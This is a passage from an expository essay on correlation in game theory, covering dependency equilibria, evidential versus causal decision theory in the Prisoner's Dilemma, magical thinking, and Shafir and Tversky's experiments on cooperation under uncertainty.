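A "signal" can be anything a choice depends on, such as a mood or an upbringing. So if two strangers' choices are correlated, either the signals they responded to were already correlated or the condition fails. Entangled particles show that a condition of this kind can fail in physics, but nobody thinks ordinary players are entangled.

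Even correlated signals can't produce every pattern of play. Suppose Ann and Bob each toss a coin in private. Ann then goes up or down, and Bob goes left or right. An observer believes the following:

| Ann's coin | Bob's coin | What the observer believes |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | Heads | They never go up and left |
| Heads | Tails | They never go down and left |
| Tails | Heads | They never go up and right |
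| Tails | Tails | They sometimes go up and left |

They couldn't manage this with signals received beforehand that have nothing to do with the coins. On some occasion, their signals would have to allow Ann to go up on tails and Bob to go left on tails. Since Ann might go up on tails, Bob must go left on heads, because they never go up and right when her coin lands tails and his lands heads. Since Bob might go left on tails, Ann must go up on heads, because they never go down and left when her coin lands heads and his lands tails. But then they would go up and left if both coins landed heads, which also never happens.

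Brandenburger adapted this argument from the physicist Lucien Hardy's theorem about quantum mechanics. An observer with these beliefs has to suppose that Ann and Bob talked after tossing their coins, or that they carried entangled particles. Brandenburger concludes that some coordination can't be reduced to separate choices based on signals.

### What players believe about each other

Correlation can also come from the players' beliefs, without signals from outside the game. Aumann's 1974 paper *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies* introduced correlated equilibrium by adding states of the world that don't affect the payoffs, as Forges and Ray discuss in a retrospective of the same name. Brandenburger and Friedenberg (2008), in *Intrinsic correlation in games*, don't add such states. They start from each player's hierarchy of beliefs, meaning what she believes about the others'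 choices, what she believes about their beliefs, and so on. A player may think that two others' choices are correlated because she thinks their hierarchies are.

Aumann gives an example of why a third player might think the other two players' choices are correlated. Suppose the third player knows that the other two went to the same business school but doesn't know what it teaches. He can expect them to act alike, even if they have never met, without being able to predict what they will do.

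In Brandenburger and Friedenberg's account, a player can regard the other players' choices as correlated with one another, but, as Spohn and his co-authors point out, she still regards her own choice as independent of theirs. In a two-player Prisoner's Dilemma, each player faces only one other person, so the account gives neither a reason to cooperate.

But a player can apply the business-school reasoning to herself. Suppose Ann plays a stranger from a large population and considers every share of cooperators from 0% to 100% equally likely. If she treats herself as a typical member of the population, her own choice is a sample of one. The probability that the stranger cooperates is then 2/3 given that she cooperates, and 1/3 given that she defects. This makes cooperating worth 1.33 and defecting 1.67, so EDT still recommends defecting.

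If instead she thinks the share of people who cooperate is equally likely to be 90% or 10%, the stranger will match her choice with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. Cooperating is now worth 1.64 and defecting 1.36.

Ann's choice and the stranger's would be correlated for her even if nothing had ever influenced them both. The correlation comes from her ignorance of the population, as the baker's came from his ignorance of the date, and it would vanish if she learned what share of people cooperate. It might vanish sooner, if she notices before acting that she is inclined to cooperate. Her inclination is already a sample of one, so acting on it gives her no more evidence about the population, and EDT then recommends defecting.

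### Partners in crime

Spohn wrote in 2007 that dependency equilibria "seem to be causal nonsense", and he had put the idea aside when it first came to him 24 years earlier. If Ann's choice depends on Bob's and Bob's depends on Ann's, each would apparently have to influence the other. Irem Portakal and Daniel Windisch, who study the geometry of Spohn's equilibria, say these equilibria suggest such a causal loop, but add that the loop may be an illusion created by a common cause the players share.

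Spohn's own answer is that a common cause can correlate the choices. With Radzvilas and Rothfus, he argues that game theorists are right to assume that the players' choices don't influence each other, but wrong to infer that the choices are probabilistically independent. In the original story of the prisoner's dilemma, the two prisoners have shaped each other's beliefs and desires over years of committing crimes together, and they may still share these after the police put them in separate cells. A defender of CDT might object that a free choice has no earlier causes. Spohn replies with the reflexive models he uses for Newcomb's problem, in which an agent's beliefs and desires cause her act.

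A pair's history could produce the probabilities in the table of eighths. Suppose half of all pairs of criminals trust each other and half are wary. In a trusting pair, each partner cooperates with probability 0.854, independently of the other. In a wary pair, each cooperates with probability 0.146. Both partners then cooperate in (0.854² + 0.146²) ÷ 2 of all pairs, which is 3/8, and the other outcomes also match the table. No message passes between the cells, and neither choice influences the other.

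But criminals with long careers presumably know whether they trust each other. If Ann knows that she and Bob trust each other, she can expect him to cooperate with probability 0.854 whatever she does. Cooperating is then worth 1.71 to her and defecting 2.71, so both theories recommend defecting. Her history explains why her choice matches Bob's so often, but once she knows that history, the match gives her no reason to cooperate.

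Spohn needs the players' choices to remain dependent given what the players know. He and his co-authors try to secure this by locating the dependence in the players' whole states of mind, which developed together and from which their choices follow. They say that Ann is aware of her own state, but that this awareness isn't like getting private information from a weather report. Yet it should affect her expectations in much the same way. If her state of mind is evidence of Bob's, she can use that evidence as soon as she is aware of her state, and her act gives her no further evidence about Bob unless it reveals something about her that she didn't know.

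Spohn also says the players are free either to break the dependence and defect or to maintain it and cooperate. A causal decision theorist will ask why Ann should maintain it, since breaking it gains her 1 whatever Bob does. Spohn can answer that if she breaks it, Bob has probably broken it too. That is true if her decision to break it is still evidence about his, which is the point in dispute.

Players might instead learn about the correlation from experience. Spohn and his co-authors suggest that each player could record which moves occur together, not just how often the other player makes each move. They consider this more reasonable because the record contains more information. It can still mislead, as the table of bread prices and sea levels did. If Ann and Bob separately lose patience and both switch from cooperating to defecting after 50 rounds, their moves match every time, but once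 the round number is known, neither move gives any further information about the other.

### Is it magical thinking?

Economists tend to think it is a mistake to infer another player's choice from your own. Daley and Sadowski's *Magical thinking* (2017) is named after the belief that your choice influences your opponent to make the same one. They compare this belief to the illusion of control, which the psychologist Ellen Langer described in 1975. Her subjects bet more on a coin toss before it happened than after the coin had landed out of sight.

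In their model, a player gives probability α to her opponent's choice matching hers exactly, and 1 − α to the opponent deciding independently. Let c be the probability that an independent opponent cooperates. With the usual payoffs, the values are:

Cooperate: 2α + (1 − α) × 2c

Defect: α + (1 − α) × (2c + 1)

Cooperating has an advantage of 2α − 1 over defecting, so the player cooperates if α is greater than 1/2. An independent opponent matches her half the time, averaged over her two options, so an α of 1/2 corresponds to a reliability of 3/4. FDT also gives an advantage of 2α − 1 for someone who thinks a stranger's program computes her own function with probability α.

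Daley and Sadowski acknowledge that in the games they study, a follower of EDT who thought her opponent was similar to her would behave exactly like a magical thinker. They say that they presuppose the magical thinker's error and don't mean to join the philosophical debate. Their data therefore can't show that people who cooperate mistakenly believe they are making their opponents cooperate. Some may believe only that someone like them will probably do the same.

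Spohn and his co-authors give the same reply, arguing that the critics wrongly infer a belief in influence from a belief in correlation. The reply is fair, because Ann can expect a match without thinking that she produces it. But she still needs evidence that Bob resembles her closely enough, and an answer to the causal decision theorist who says that resemblance is no reason to cooperate.

The symmetry of the game doesn't show that the players' choices are correlated. Lawrence Davis argued in 1977 that players in the same situation act the same way, so only mutual cooperation and mutual defection are possible, and both players should prefer mutual cooperation. Spohn agrees with the conclusion but finds the argument too quick, since mutual defection fits the principle equally well. The principle is also doubtful, because two players who each decide by tossing a coin are in the same situation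 but choose differently half the time.

The game theorist Ken Binmore explains cooperation without giving up independence. He argues that people in real life are always in the middle of repeated games, and that they shouldn't confuse the equilibria of those games with equilibria in the laboratory. Suppose Ann and Bob both cooperate until one of them defects, and then both defect from then on. Let d be the chance, after each round, that they will play another. Cooperating throughout is worth 2 ÷ (1 − d) in total, and defecting now is worth 3 + d ÷ (1 − d), so cooperating is at least as good when d is 1/2 or more. CDT can recommend cooperating because Ann's choice in one round affects what Bob does in the next.

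Spohn and his co-authors object that such results depend on highly idealised assumptions and leave a player's reasons in any single round unclear. They want to explain why people cooperate when they will play only once. Binmore's approach can still explain some of this cooperation if people carry habits from repeated games into a single one, and this explanation would not require their choices to be correlated.

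Other game theorists add a causal link to the single game. In Moshe Tennenholtz's program equilibrium (2004), each player submits a computer program that can read the other player's program before choosing a move. Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass (2018) model "translucent" players, who think others might notice if they switched strategies, for example by reading their faces.

### When players know the other's move

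The psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky tested how people play when they do and don't know what the other player has done. In the experiments they describe in *Thinking through uncertainty* (1992), people played one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas on a computer. In some games they learned the other player's move before choosing, and in others they didn't. The rates of cooperation were:

| What the player knew | Share who cooperated |
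|---|---|
| The other player had defected | 3% |
| The other player had cooperated | 16% |
| Nothing about the other's move | 37% |

If people decided by considering each of the other player's possible moves in turn, the last figure would be a weighted average of the first two, between 3% and 16%. Instead, it is more than twice the higher one. Many players defected both when they knew the other had defected and when they knew the other had cooperated, but cooperated when they didn't know. This violates the statistician Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle, that if you would make the same choice knowing something is true as knowing it is false, you should also make that choice when you don't know which it is.

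Kindness doesn't explain the result. Daley and Sadowski note that someone who wants to repay cooperation should cooperate most when she knows the other player has cooperated.

EDT explains rather well why Ann might defect when she knows Bob's move but cooperate when she doesn't. Once she knows his move, her own is no evidence about it, and defecting gets her 1 more. If she doesn't know his move and thinks he is likely enough to match hers, cooperating has the higher expected value. Savage's sure-thing principle is a form of dominance reasoning, and a follower of EDT accepts it only if the unknown fact is independent of her choice.

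Shafir and Tversky instead prefer the explanation that people facing uncertainty often don't think through what they would do in each case. They also discuss "quasi-magical thinking", in which people act as if they could influence an outcome without really believing they can. The percentages fit this as well as they fit EDT or Daley and Sadowski's model.

A further experiment could separate some of these explanations. Suppose Ann never learns Bob's move but knows whether he has already made it. If she follows EDT, the timing should make no difference, because Bob's choice is equally correlated with hers in both cases. If she at least half believes that she can influence him, she should cooperate less often when he has already moved, just as Langer's subjects bet less on a coin that had already landed.
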